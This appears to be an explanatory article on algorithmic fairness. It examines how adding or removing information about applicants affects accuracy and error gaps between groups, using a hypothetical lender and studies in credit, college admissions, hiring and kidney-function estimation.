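With unlimited data, a lender could ignore a useless feature, but with limited data the trained model may still rely on it. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies models with more features than training cases, where many sets of weights fit the data perfectly and the algorithm picks the one with the smallest weights.

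In one example, the outcome is twice the sum of three features. An extra feature equals the first, plus twice the second, minus twice the third, so it adds no information. The only training case has a value of one for the first feature and zero for the other two. Without the extra feature, the model puts a weight of 2 on the first and ignores the others. With it, the model can fit the case using smaller weights, 1 on the first feature and 1 on the extra one. This in effect gives the second feature a weight of 2, which is correct, and the third a weight of −2, which is worse than ignoring it. Predictions therefore improve for people who differ mainly in the second feature and get worse for people who differ mainly in the third. The lender could not have used the training data to tell which group would benefit.

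They found the same pattern in a neural network trained on 1,000 photographs to recognise whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. The extra feature was whether the celebrity wore earrings.

| People in the photographs | Share | Accuracy without the earrings feature | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 82.0% | 85.4% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 85.2% | 79.6% |
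| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 84.1% | 95.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 59.1% | 33.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 82.5% | 83.5% |

The feature raised overall accuracy by one percentage point but made the model wrong about two thirds of the people who wore only earrings. These groups are not protected groups, and they are defined partly by whether the feature misleads, so some contrast in accuracy between them is unsurprising. The size of the contrast still shows that overall accuracy can be a poor guide to accuracy within groups.

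Removing a feature can narrow the gap between groups but make some errors more common. Khani and Liang also trained a model to detect toxic comments, with and without words such as "gay" and "Chinese". Removing the words narrowed the largest gap between identity terms from 70 to 28 percentage points for toxic comments and from 21 to 2 points for harmless ones. Among comments containing "gay", the share of harmless comments wrongly flagged fell by 19 points, but the share of toxic comments missed rose by 40 points.

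More training data reduced the effect of the misleading feature in another of their experiments. But *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) found that, in intensive-care records, adding patients from a group did not reliably improve predictions for that group.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) explains that a single model tends to rely on simple features that suit the majority, even when one set of features could work for every group. The stronger the misleading correlation in the data, the more a minority gains from a separate classifier. Using separate classifiers raises the question of whether a lender should know which group each applicant belongs to.

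### The protected attribute as a feature

The address record is the best case for using group membership. A lender that doesn't know applicants' groups accepts everyone who stayed at one address and makes 800 errors, 600 of them on Green applicants. If it knows the groups, it can accept Blue applicants who stayed and Green applicants who moved. It then makes 600 errors, and only Green decisions change. COMPAS scores, which overstate women's risk, are a real example of the same problem.

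Once the lender has the credit record, knowing the group prevents no further errors unless the lender is also correcting the gap. In that case, it lets the lender satisfy equal opportunity with 650 errors instead of 1,000.

For the Red and Grey applicants, by contrast, telling the lender an applicant's group does the same harm as telling it the postcode. Including group as a feature is therefore safe only if something also limits how the lender uses it.

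Mortgage data suggest that American lenders would gain little accuracy from using race. In Fuster and colleagues' tests, adding race to the random forest raised the area under the curve for predicting default from 0.8634 to 0.8641. The main reason to let lenders use race is therefore to let them correct their errors, and the law is strictest about that use. According to *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, people commonly read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as ruling out separate models for different groups, even when there is a good reason for them.

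In medicine, the debate over race-blind algorithms tends to set people who want the most accurate predictions against people who want the smallest disparities. Liang and colleagues found that, in the two health datasets, neither side would gain much from separate linear models for each group. The most accurate models barely changed, and a single model could already achieve perfect equality, though with less accuracy. People who gave some weight to both aims would benefit, because separate models let them narrow the gap while losing less accuracy.

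When a regulator blurs only Blue records, the lender applies one rule to everybody and never learns who is Blue. But two applicants with identical true records can still get different decisions because of their group, and Liang and colleagues leave open whether the law should treat that as discrimination.

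## Choosing which information to collect, about whom, and at what cost

For the same price, a lender can buy records that close the gap between groups or records that widen it, so it needs to know where its predictions fail before buying any. One error rate per group is only a coarse guide, because the Green applicants may include many people whose credit records predict repayment fairly well and a smaller number whose records are useless for predicting it.

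### Finding where information is missing

Chen and colleagues split each group's error into noise, bias and variance, and propose a way to find where noise contributes most to the error. An analyst sorts people into clusters by something other than the protected attribute, such as occupation, and compares the groups' error rates within each cluster. A large difference marks a cluster where new features might help. If people in that cluster have different outcomes but the current features can't tell them apart, an unrecorded fact may distinguish them.

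The clusters in the census income data come from splitting people on one feature at a time. One split separated executives and managers, 12% of the sample, from everyone else. The table gives the share of high earners the model missed.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Executives and managers | 41.2% | 15.7% |
| All other occupations | 54.3% | 46.1% |

Among managers, the model missed women 2.6 times as often as men. In other jobs the gap was much smaller, even though men were almost three times as likely as women to earn over $50,000 (26% against 9%). Chen and colleagues suspect that the census variables explain more of the variation in pay among male managers than among female ones. They also suspect that finer categories of managerial job would help, but they didn't try adding them.

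The widest gap and the worst predictions can occur in different clusters. The model missed more than half of the high-earning women outside management, a larger share than among women managers. An analyst who cared mainly about how often the model misses high-earning women would start with those outside management.

Clinical notes aren't sorted into categories, so Chen and colleagues used a topic model, an algorithm that finds sets of words that tend to occur together, to extract 50 topics from the intensive care patients' notes. One patient's notes can be partly about cancer and partly about heart disease, so each patient counted towards a topic's error rate in proportion to the share of their notes about it. Calculated this way, error rates across the five ethnic groups ranged from 12% to 30% for cancer patients and from 5% to 20% for heart conditions. Many other topics had similar rates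 across the groups.

These figures call for caution because there are 250 error rates, one for each combination of 50 topics and five groups, and only about 570 of the patients were Asian and 880 Hispanic. Even if the model were equally accurate for everybody, a test with the usual 5% false-alarm rate would flag two or three topics. Chen and colleagues averaged their results over 50 random splits of the data, which makes the numbers more stable but doesn't correct for searching 50 topics for the striking ones. Choosing the topics on one half of the patients and measuring the gaps on the other would be safer.

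Notes like these also contain facts that nobody has turned into features. The model in this experiment used only how often each of the 10,000 most common words appeared. A language model could extract facts such as the stage of a cancer from the same notes, without further tests or questions for the patient. It couldn't recover what the staff never wrote down, so if they write less about some patients, those patients will benefit less.

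### Testing a feature before buying it

Chen and colleagues advise estimating how useful a candidate feature is before collecting it on a large scale. The simplest way is to run a pilot. Suppose the lender buys rent records, at $22 each, for 100 randomly chosen Green applicants whose outcomes it knows. On average, the two records lead to different decisions for 44 of them, and the rent record is right for about 32 and wrong for about 12. Using the rent record therefore leads to 20 fewer errors on average, but a sample of 100 could easily show a reduction of anywhere from 8 to 32, or roughly 80 to 320 per 1,000 applicants.

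The full set of records costs $22,000 and each error costs $100, so the records must prevent 220 errors to pay for themselves. For an unconstrained lender they would actually prevent 200, but this pilot is too small to show whether the number is above or below 220. The lender would need about 4,000 files to find out, four times its number of Green applicants. However, buying the records by mistake would lose it only $2,000, less than the $2,200 cost of the pilot.

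A lender under equalised odds can tell from the same 100 files that the rent records are worth buying. Green's estimated error rate with those records is about 20%, plus or minus eight points. Even at 28%, with the errors split evenly between repayers and defaulters, the lender would make 560 errors instead of 800, and avoiding those 240 errors is worth more than the records cost.

The lender will have difficulty finding applicants "whose outcomes it knows". Among Green applicants, it has lent only to those with good credit records. For 500 of these, using rent records would lead it to refuse 160 defaulters and 60 repayers, a net reduction of 100 errors. The other 100 errors avoided concern people with poor credit records and good rent records, to whom it has never lent. A pilot on past borrowers would therefore miss half of the benefit. To measure the rest, the lender has to make some loans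 it would normally refuse, or find out how refused applicants handled other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did with mortgages.

It also has to get the rent records as they stood on the day of each application. A record pulled today for someone who defaulted two years ago may include rent missed because of the same crisis that caused the default, which would make the feature look more predictive than it is.

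### Asking for more only when it is needed

A lender can buy more records for some applicants than for others. In *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018) proposed collecting more information about people who are harder to classify, as a hospital orders further tests until it is sure enough of a diagnosis. They aimed to equalise error rates without the randomised decisions that post-processing often needs. They limited the average number of features per person and assumed that every feature costs the same.

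One version sets a budget for each group. The decision maker ranks the features by how much the model relies on them, then uses the top few for the well-predicted group and more for the other. The lender would use the credit record for Blue applicants and both records for Green ones. This puts both groups at (0.2, 0.8) and costs half as much as buying rent records for all 2,000 applicants.

The other version sets a separate information budget for each person. The lender chooses a lower and an upper limit, for example 25% and 75%, and estimates the chance of repayment from one feature. If necessary, it adds features one at a time until the estimate falls outside the limits, the features run out or further ones no longer make the estimate noticeably more certain, and then it decides. Blue applicants score 80% or 20% on the credit record alone, so the lender stops there. Green applicants score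 60% or 40%, so it also asks for the rent record. Their scores become 86%, 73%, 27% or 14%, and with no features left, the lender accepts everyone above 50%.

The order in which the lender asks for records matters too. Noriega-Campero and colleagues also tried choosing the next feature separately for each person, picking the one expected to move the estimate most. For a Green applicant about whom the lender knows nothing else, the estimate starts at 50%. The credit record would move it by 10 points and the rent record by 30, so the lender should ask for the rent record first. The estimate then becomes 80% or 20%, and the lender can stop. With this method, every applicant, Blue or Green, hands over one record.

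This requires a model that can make an estimate from any subset of the features. They used a random forest, in which each tree is a series of questions about a person. When an answer is missing, the algorithm follows both branches and takes a weighted average of the resulting estimates.

| Data | Size | Features | Outcome | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican household survey, 2016 | 70,305 households | 183 | below the poverty line | younger and older families; urban and rural |
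| US census | 49,000 people | 14 | earns over $50,000 | white and non-white |
| German loans | 1,000 people | 24 | creditworthy | above and below average age |
| Heart health | 906 people | 17 | has a heart condition | above and below average age |

On the Mexican and American data, group budgets gave both groups much lower error rates than a randomised method that keeps scores calibrated while equalising one kind of error, when both methods could use the same total amount of information. The experiments on equalised odds used the Mexican, German and heart data and compared group budgets and individual inquiry with the randomised method of Hardt and colleagues. Under a tight budget, active collection gave fewer errors of both kinds at most points on the trade-off between them, and individual inquiry tended to do better than group budgets.

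On the American income data, no division of the budget produced a classifier that satisfied equalised odds, meaning equal true positive and false positive rates for white and non-white people.

The comparison is partly about cost, because a lottery wastes information that the decision maker has already paid for, whereas a group budget avoids buying it. If every feature were free and none could further improve predictions for the worse-predicted group, a group budget could equalise error rates only by using less information about the better-predicted group, which would be levelling down too. Two of the datasets are also small. With a fifth of the German data set aside for testing, the false positive rate for older applicants depends on about two dozen people.

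The method also doesn't reduce data collection at the start, because the model must learn from past cases in which every feature is recorded. Someone had to ask 70,305 households about all 183 items before anyone could work out which households needed fewer questions. A lender with no rent records can't use active inquiry to learn that they are worth collecting.

### Whose outcomes to record first

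When the lender starts recording a new feature, it must also decide how many borrowers from each group to follow. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* derives the best split for a single linear model serving two groups, and that split depends on what the lender already knows.

Suppose it has the characteristics of its whole applicant pool but repayment outcomes for only a few people. It should then gather more outcomes from a group the more weight it gives that group, the noisier the group's outcomes and the more varied its characteristics. This extends an old rule from survey sampling, Neyman allocation, which in its simplest form is

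sample from a group ∝ weight of the group × spread of its outcomes.

With credit records alone, the spread around the predicted chance is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.40 for Blue and √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49 for Green. A lender that gives the groups equal weight and can follow 1,000 borrowers would choose about 450 Blue and 550 Green.

If the lender must also learn how the characteristics are distributed, and those that predict default differ markedly between the groups, it should follow similar numbers of applicants from each group, even if it cares more about one. A lender with ten Blue applicants for every Green one would have to follow a much larger share of the Green ones. The lender could instead use a separate model for each group, but in preliminary tests Chen and colleagues found that this raised both groups' error rates, since each model had fewer people to learn from.

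*The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (2026) addresses the related problem of finding the best policy that keeps the gap between groups within a tolerance. Its method takes a pilot sample for every combination of policy and group, then allocates further samples step by step. The paper measures the implementation cost of a fairness rule as the number of samples needed to pick the right policy 95% of the time. The lender's close call over rent records takes many samples to settle for a similar reason. The closer the true value is to a cutoff, the more samples are needed to tell which side it is on.

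### What the people asked have to give

Noriega-Campero and colleagues mention that people can lose money, opportunities and privacy through inquiry, but they leave these losses out of their calculations. In the lender example, all 1,000 Green applicants must hand over their rent history, which may include old addresses and disputes with landlords. The record changes the decision for 440 of them, while the other 560 get the same decision they would have got without disclosing it.

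Some applicants have no rent record, perhaps because they live with relatives. Suppose this is true of one in five Green applicants, regardless of their credit record or whether they would repay. If the lender uses only the credit record for these people, it makes 240 errors on Green applicants and accepts 76% of Green repayers. If it treats a missing rent record as a bad one, it makes 260 errors and accepts 64%. It then refuses 60 repayers with good credit records, who used to get loans, because they have no rent record.

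The lender could instead use rent records only to approve people. It would accept everyone with a good credit record, as before, and ask only the 500 with poor ones for their rent history. No Green applicant would lose a loan, and half as many would have to disclose their rent history. Errors on Green applicants would fall from 400 to 300, though a lender that used both records freely would make only 200. The gap between groups would also reverse, with 92% of Green repayers getting loans against 80% of Blue ones.

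Although individual inquiry applies the same limits to everyone, it asks more of people whom the existing records describe badly, so the group that the lender already serves worse is questioned more closely. Some people will give up. Suppose a quarter of Green applicants abandon the application when the lender asks for rent records, regardless of their records and prospects. Then 375 Green repayers remain and 300 get a loan. That is as many as before the lender asked for any extra information, yet an audit of completed applications would show a true positive rate of 80% in both groups. A lender that adds a question should therefore count the people who leave at that point.

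Asking only Green applicants also means acting on their group, which American credit law may forbid. If the lender ignored the group, a good credit record would indicate a 70% chance of repayment and a poor one 30%. Both are between the limits of 25% and 75%, so the lender would have to ask all 2,000 applicants and pay $44,000.

### Does the law require a search?

American disparate impact law comes close to requiring companies to search for less discriminatory alternatives. Cases typically proceed in three steps. The challenger shows that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group, the company shows that the practice serves a legitimate purpose, and the challenger can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that purpose too. This gives companies a reason to look for alternatives first, and Black and colleagues have argued that a reasonable search should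 be a duty. A 2013 housing department rule, described in the Federal Register (2026), put a similar three-step framework into the regulations for housing and mortgages.

Whether the search for alternatives has to include new variables can decide a case. Suppose the lender requires a 70% chance of repayment. With only credit records, it has to refuse every Green applicant, but with rent records it can accept 500, who repay as often as the accepted Blue applicants. The lender wins if only existing features count, because it has no alternative, but if rent records count, it had a good one.

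The argument for counting additional features as alternatives is that rent records, for example, serve the lender's stated purpose just as well. If lenders were responsible only for the features they already had, they could also protect themselves by never collecting others. But a lender could always collect more facts, and nobody can prove that none of them would have worked better. A workable duty would probably cover only features that are already on sale at a price that a pilot could justify. Lenders have hardly tested this, since those that Black and colleagues interviewed mostly searched for alternatives by removing features.

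### The rules in late 2026

Federal agencies have been moving away from disparate impact liability since 2025, when Executive Order 14281 required them to eliminate it as far as possible. Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026) quotes the order's principle that equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes". Hardt and colleagues' criterion has a similar name, but a lender can violate it without intentionally treating anyone differently.

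For credit in general, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued its rule against disparate impact claims on April 22, 2026. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the agency had never before taken this position on the nearly 50-year-old Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Venable reports that the agency's supervisors now look for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A lender's failure to think of buying rent records is not, by itself, such evidence.

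Other changes affect data collection more directly. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which extend credit to disadvantaged groups. Such a programme might have let a lender ask only Green applicants for rent records. Under a separate rule of May 1, 2026, small-business lenders no longer have to report their reasons for refusals or detailed categories of race and ethnicity. Outsiders will find it harder to identify subgroups in that data that lenders serve badly.

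Mortgages also come under the Fair Housing Act. In January 2026, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to rescind its disparate impact regulations and leave the question to the courts. The proposal doesn't appear to have become final. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* argues that claims would survive the change but be harder to bring. HUD had already decided in September 2025 to prioritize intentional discrimination, according to NAA's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, and the Justice Department rescinded disparate impact provisions of its own that December. The Education Department did the same for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

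Some states are moving the other way. On September 17, 2026, 14 state attorneys general said in guidance that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey's rule, adopted in December 2025, comes closest to a duty to search for less discriminatory alternatives. According to Romero's account of the Mortgage Bankers Association's suit against the rule, it makes housing and mortgage businesses prove that they had no less discriminatory way to reach their goal. The association says that this reverses federal law. It also objects that challengers may rely on census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, though census figures would help to reveal people who gave up or never applied.

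No judge had ruled on the suit when Romero reported it in September. If the rule survives, a New Jersey mortgage lender that refused every Green applicant would have to show that it had no better way to assess them. That would be difficult if a competitor was already using rent records.

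## What happened when lenders, colleges, employers and doctors changed the information they used

Real institutions often add or drop information about people, as the lender does with rent records, and researchers have measured the effects. Few studies measure error rates, because an institution sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. Most count approvals, admissions or callbacks instead.

### More precise credit scores for mortgage applicants

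Blattner and Nelson asked how American mortgage lending would change if credit scores were as precise for minority applicants as for everyone else. No such scores exist, so they built a model of lenders and fitted it to real applications.

To estimate how well lenders tell good risks from bad ones, Blattner and Nelson used the inspections that regulators carry out under the Community Reinvestment Act. Banks lend more in eligible neighbourhoods shortly before an inspection, and the extra borrowers are people they would otherwise have narrowly refused. If a bank sorts applicants well, these marginal borrowers should default much more often than its average borrower. Among non-minority borrowers who refinanced, 6.3% of the marginal ones and 4.2% of all borrowers fell behind on payments within two years. Among minority borrowers who refinanced, the figures were 6.9% and 5.5%. The smaller difference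 suggests that banks sort minority applicants less well, although the estimates are too imprecise to show this alone. Blattner and Nelson combined them with data on scores and approvals, and estimated that the noise in credit scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for non-minority applicants.

They then gave the disadvantaged groups scores as precise as those of other applicants and let the simulated lenders decide again. In the table, a good risk is someone a lender would approve if it knew their exact chance of default.

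| | Approved | Good risks among the refused | Bad risks among the approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-minority, actual scores | 54.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Minority, actual scores | 37.4% | 9.7% | 14.1% |
| Minority, equally precise scores | 45.4% | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| Higher-income, actual scores | 53.5% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| Low-income, actual scores | 35.7% | 6.2% | 9.9% |
| Low-income, equally precise scores | 36.5% | 8.6% | 5.5% |

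Equal precision would cut the gap in approval rates between minority and non-minority applicants by nearly half, from 17.1 to 9.1 percentage points. These columns show mistakes among refused and approved applicants, whereas equal opportunity is measured by mistakes among the good risks. Converting the figures to that measure gives approval rates of about 84% for minority good risks and 97% for non-minority ones. Equal precision would raise the minority rate to about 93%.

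Low-income applicants gain much less. Their approval gap shrinks only from 17.8 to 17.0 points, and a refused applicant is more likely than before to be a good risk. More precise scores would mainly help lenders spot the bad risks they now approve. The data on this group are also the weakest, since the estimated default rate for marginal low-income borrowers, 13.8%, has a standard error of 7.9 points.

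In another simulation, lenders had only applicants' credit scores. The share of good risks among refused applicants rose from 9.7% to 14.0% for minority applicants and from 3.2% to 3.9% for non-minority applicants. The other information lenders already collect therefore helps the badly scored group more.

Using more of the data in the same credit file improved predictions about equally for minority and non-minority applicants. Blattner and Nelson compared a model that used only a commercial score with one that used 219 variables from the file and a more flexible algorithm. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.829 to 0.887 for non-minority applicants and from 0.774 to 0.840 for minority applicants, which left most of the gap in place. They conclude that disadvantaged groups need more opportunities to generate credit records. When lenders refuse someone because of a thin file, that person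 gets no loan to add to it, so the file can stay thin.

### Bank account data

Bank statements are the closest real counterpart to the rent records. Lenders can use an account's deposits, withdrawals and balances, which the industry calls cash-flow data, to judge people who have borrowed little.

FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025) tested the value of bank data for consumer loans. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, combined anonymous files from a national credit bureau with bank data from a company that compiles it, and built models with and without the bank data. It compared the predictions with the actual performance of accounts opened in 2018 and 2019, according to SME Finance Forum's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2026), a summary of the work. Adding bank data to credit bureau data improved accuracy and access to credit, but moving from traditional statistics to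 machine learning improved them more, and doing both worked best. As an illustration, FinRegLab notes that a 4% rise in the number of borrowers judged creditworthy would mean about two million more credit card accounts and 152,000 more mortgages at 2023 volumes.

FinRegLab reports that limitations in its data made it difficult to evaluate the effect on people with little or no credit history, who are the most likely to benefit. So the study is better evidence that bank data help on average than that they help people like the Green applicants.

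*Sharpening the Focus* (Howell and Matsumoto, 2025), produced with FinRegLab, studied more than 38,000 small-business loans that two online lenders made between 2015 and early 2024. Cash-flow data helped most with owners who had low credit scores and young firms. FinRegLab also looked at low-scoring owners in postcodes with lower incomes and more Black and Hispanic residents. Some effects were stronger there, but many seemed to come from the owners' low scores rather than their businesses' locations. A feature can thus help a group because more of its members have low scores. The study included only approved loans, so it can't show how many good borrowers the lenders refused.

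### Applicants who hid scores that would have helped them

When the pandemic closed test centres, many American colleges reduced the information they used by making it optional to submit scores from the SAT and ACT, the standard admissions tests.

Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025), in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, studied the effects at Dartmouth College, where they work. They compared applicants from 2017 and 2018, who had to submit test scores, with those from 2021 and 2022, who did not. Applications rose from 42,000 to 57,000, and 46% of the later applicants withheld their scores. Some of these applicants had sent a score and then asked the college not to use it, so the researchers could see about 5,000 of the 26,000 withheld scores.

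Applicants count as less advantaged here if they are the first in their family to attend college, come from one of the most disadvantaged fifth of high schools, or live in a neighbourhood with below-median income. When Dartmouth required scores, it admitted 8.0% of less advantaged applicants who scored between 1400 and 1440 out of 1600, and 3.8% of the others in that range, because admissions officers judge a score against the applicant's background. Applicants didn't know how much this mattered. Once scores were optional, only about half of the applicants in this range submitted them, in both groups.

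Withholding a high test score hurt less advantaged applicants' chances of admission much more than other applicants'. Among less advantaged applicants who scored 1420 or more, 2.9% of those who withheld the score got in, compared with 10.2% of those who submitted it. Among applicants who scored 1450 to 1490, submitting the score raised the admission rate from 2.8% to 8.1% for first-generation applicants and from 2.6% to 3.6% for everyone else. Admissions officers knew how to read transcripts from the schools that advantaged applicants attend, so they could often recognise a strong student from those schools without a score.

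These are admission rates among people with the same score, not among people who would have done equally well at college. Applicants also chose whether to submit their scores, so those who withheld them may differ in other ways from those who didn't. To fill in the remaining hidden scores, Sacerdote and colleagues assumed that the distribution of scores within each group had stayed the same while the number of applications grew by 35%. But the difference is large enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

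The policy probably helped less advantaged applicants with lower scores, who did better by withholding them, and perhaps some advantaged applicants who took the places that high scorers lost. Its effects nationally also seem to have been mixed. *Test-Optional College Admissions* (Avery, Shi and Magouirk, 2025) used data from the largest American application platform for 2018 to 2021. It found that elite colleges enrolled more students with high grades and lower scores, particularly first-generation and lower-income students, while more high scorers enrolled at less selective colleges.

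Many of the most selective colleges have since started requiring test scores again. Columbia will be the last Ivy League university to do so, for the 2027–28 admissions cycle, according to EdSurge's *College Admissions Testing is Returning to Mixed Reactions*. But only 161 of 2,247 colleges require scores for 2026–27, according to a count by the campaign group FairTest reported in The Washington Times (2026). The University of California stopped considering scores when it settled a lawsuit. More than 1,300 of its faculty have signed letters asking the university to bring them back, but in July 2026 a faculty board indefinitely withdrew its timetable for reconsidering their use, according to Daily Bruin's *UC board rescinds original timeline to reconsider SAT, ACT in admissions* (2026).

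### Barriers to taking the test

A required test also excludes strong students who never take it. Garg, Li and Monachou (2020), in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, cite an estimate that for every ten poor students who score well enough for college on the SAT or ACT, another five would score that well but take neither test. They built a model to weigh this loss against the information the test provides.

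In the model, advantaged and disadvantaged students are equally able on average, and ability varies by the same amount in both groups. The college sees noisy signals of ability, such as grades and recommendations, and makes the best estimate it can for each student. The estimates for a group have a variance of

σ² × *P* / (1/σ² + *P*),

where σ² is the variance of true ability and *P* is the total precision of the group's signals. Each signal contributes 1 divided by the variance of its noise. With poor signals, the estimates cluster around the average, so few members of the group stand out enough for a selective college to admit them.

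Suppose that ability has a variance of 1 and that half of all students are disadvantaged. Grades have a noise variance of 1 for advantaged students and 5 for disadvantaged ones, while the test has a noise variance of 1 for everyone. The college admits a fifth of all students.

| Policy | Disadvantaged share of those admitted |
|---|---|
| Test required, everyone can take it | 47% |
| Test required, two thirds of disadvantaged students can take it | 38% |
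| Test required, 40% of disadvantaged students can take it | 27% |
| No test | 34% |

Dropping the test makes the college more diverse if fewer than about 56% of disadvantaged students can take it, and less diverse if more can. Garg, Li and Monachou prove that such a threshold exists in general. They also prove that when there are no barriers to taking the test, dropping it always lowers the average ability of the students the college admits from each group, but may raise or lower diversity. Dropping the test widens the gap in admission chances between equally able students from the two groups, at least among the most able.

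They set the model's noise levels using records from the University of Texas at Austin for students who enrolled between 1992 and 1997. They measured ability by grades after the first year, and split students by how well off their high schools were. Then they simulated 10,000 applicants for 1,000 places. Half the applicants were disadvantaged, and 40% of that half took the test. In the table, each pair shows the result with the test and then without it.

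| What the college sees besides the test | Who takes the test | Average later grades (out of 4) | Disadvantaged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school class rank | those likely to get in | 3.42, 3.33 | 40.8%, 35.7% |
| High school class rank | a random 40% | 3.38, 3.33 | 23.7%, 35.7% |
| First-year college grades | those likely to get in | 3.76, 3.74 | 52.5%, 52.4% |
| First-year college grades | a random 40% | 3.66, 3.74 | 29.4%, 52.4% |

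Dropping the test requirement improves both results when the college's other information is good and access to the test is random. It worsens both if strong students find a way to take the test and the college would otherwise have only class rank. A college's best policy can also depend on what its competitors require, because some students won't pay for a test that only one college requires.

The simulated applicants were all students the university had admitted, and nearly all had taken a test, so the barriers to testing are assumptions. For both groups in the Texas data, class rank was a more precise signal of later grades than the test. At Dartmouth, the test explained 22% of the variation in first-year grades and high school grades explained 9%, so dropping the test loses more information there.

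The evidence on applicants is mixed too. After the University of California, Berkeley stopped requiring the GRE, a test for graduate applicants, total graduate applications rose by 19% and doctoral applications from underrepresented minorities rose by 42%, as one would expect if the test had been a barrier. But Avery and colleagues found that underrepresented students did not apply to elite colleges at higher rates when undergraduate admissions tests became optional, and the share of Dartmouth's applicants who were less advantaged fell slightly. For colleges like these, the loss of information probably mattered more than the barrier. Several states have lowered the barrier without losing the information by paying for a college admissions test and giving it to every public high school student.

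### A job test and a missing question

In *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, Autor and Scarborough (2004) studied a national retailer whose 1,363 stores replaced informal screening of job applicants with a test over the course of a year. They found that workers hired using the test were more productive, staying at least 10% longer at the median. Although minority applicants did worse on the test, it had no measurable effect on minority hiring, and the gains in productivity were equally large for minority and other workers.

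Their most plausible explanation is that both the test and the earlier screening were unbiased. If store managers already had an accurate idea of how the groups differed on average, they would learn nothing new about those averages from the test, but it would help them distinguish between applicants from the same group. By correcting managers' errors, the test would have reduced minority hiring if they had previously overrated minority applicants and increased it if they had underrated them.

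The study measured only how long new hires stayed, so a gap in true positive rates could have narrowed or widened without appearing in the results.

In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr studied the effect of removing information from job applications. Many American states and cities forbid employers to ask about criminal records on application forms. Supporters hope this will help Black men, who are more likely to have a record. Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after such rules took effect. They randomly varied whether the applicant had a felony conviction and whether his name was distinctively Black or white.

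Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without one. At the companies that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more afterwards. Employers seem to have guessed from race who had a record once they could no longer ask.

Because Agan and Starr assigned the names and records themselves, the difference in callbacks between otherwise identical applicants is due to how employers reacted to those names and records. But the experiment recorded callbacks rather than hiring, and the fictitious men had no later job performance to compare with the employers' decisions. It therefore measures unequal treatment of matching applications, not unequal error rates among people who would have done the job well.

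The ban on asking about criminal records most clearly harmed Black applicants who didn't have one. The question had let them show that they had no record, which employers otherwise doubted. Better information about these applicants would address that doubt, as would a rule that employers can't evade by inferring race from names, but the ban provided neither.

### Kidney function without race

Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, together with age and sex to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. From 2009, a widely used equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. A higher estimate means healthier kidneys, so the adjustment could delay a Black patient's diagnosis or placement on a transplant list.

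Lesley Inker and colleagues tested alternative equations in 2021, in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. They compared estimates of GFR, the kidneys' filtration rate in millilitres per minute for a standard body size, with direct measurements in 4,050 people.

| Equation using creatinine | Median error, Black patients | Median error, other patients |
|---|---|---|
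| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the adjustment left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The old equation had larger errors for Black patients than for others, and it made Black patients look healthier than they were. Leaving out the race adjustment made them look too sick, by a larger margin. Refitting the equation without race split the error between the groups, but the gap between their errors was still about 7.5 units, more than twice the gap under the old equation.

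Cystatin C, a second blood marker, is a protein that the kidneys also filter. Equations that used both creatinine and cystatin C, with no race term, were more accurate than the new equation based on creatinine alone, and the difference between the groups was smaller. This is the clearest of the medical cases for an additional feature, because the study measured the outcome directly for everyone in it, including people a doctor might not have treated.

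The measure is still the average error of the estimates, not a true positive rate. To calculate a true positive rate, a hospital would have to choose a threshold, such as the filtration rate at which it lists patients for a transplant, and count the patients whose estimates put them on the wrong side of it. A lower estimate can bring a patient earlier treatment, but it can also rule out some drugs or disqualify a would-be kidney donor. Cystatin C costs more to test than creatinine, and conditions such as inflammation can affect its level.

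### Reading more from the same X-ray

Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than white patients whose X-rays doctors grade as equally severe. The extra pain may have causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the grading may miss something in the knee.

In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network on patients' X-rays to predict how much pain they reported, rather than to copy radiologists' grades. The standard grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. Results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education. The network accounted for less of the gaps when its training data were less diverse.

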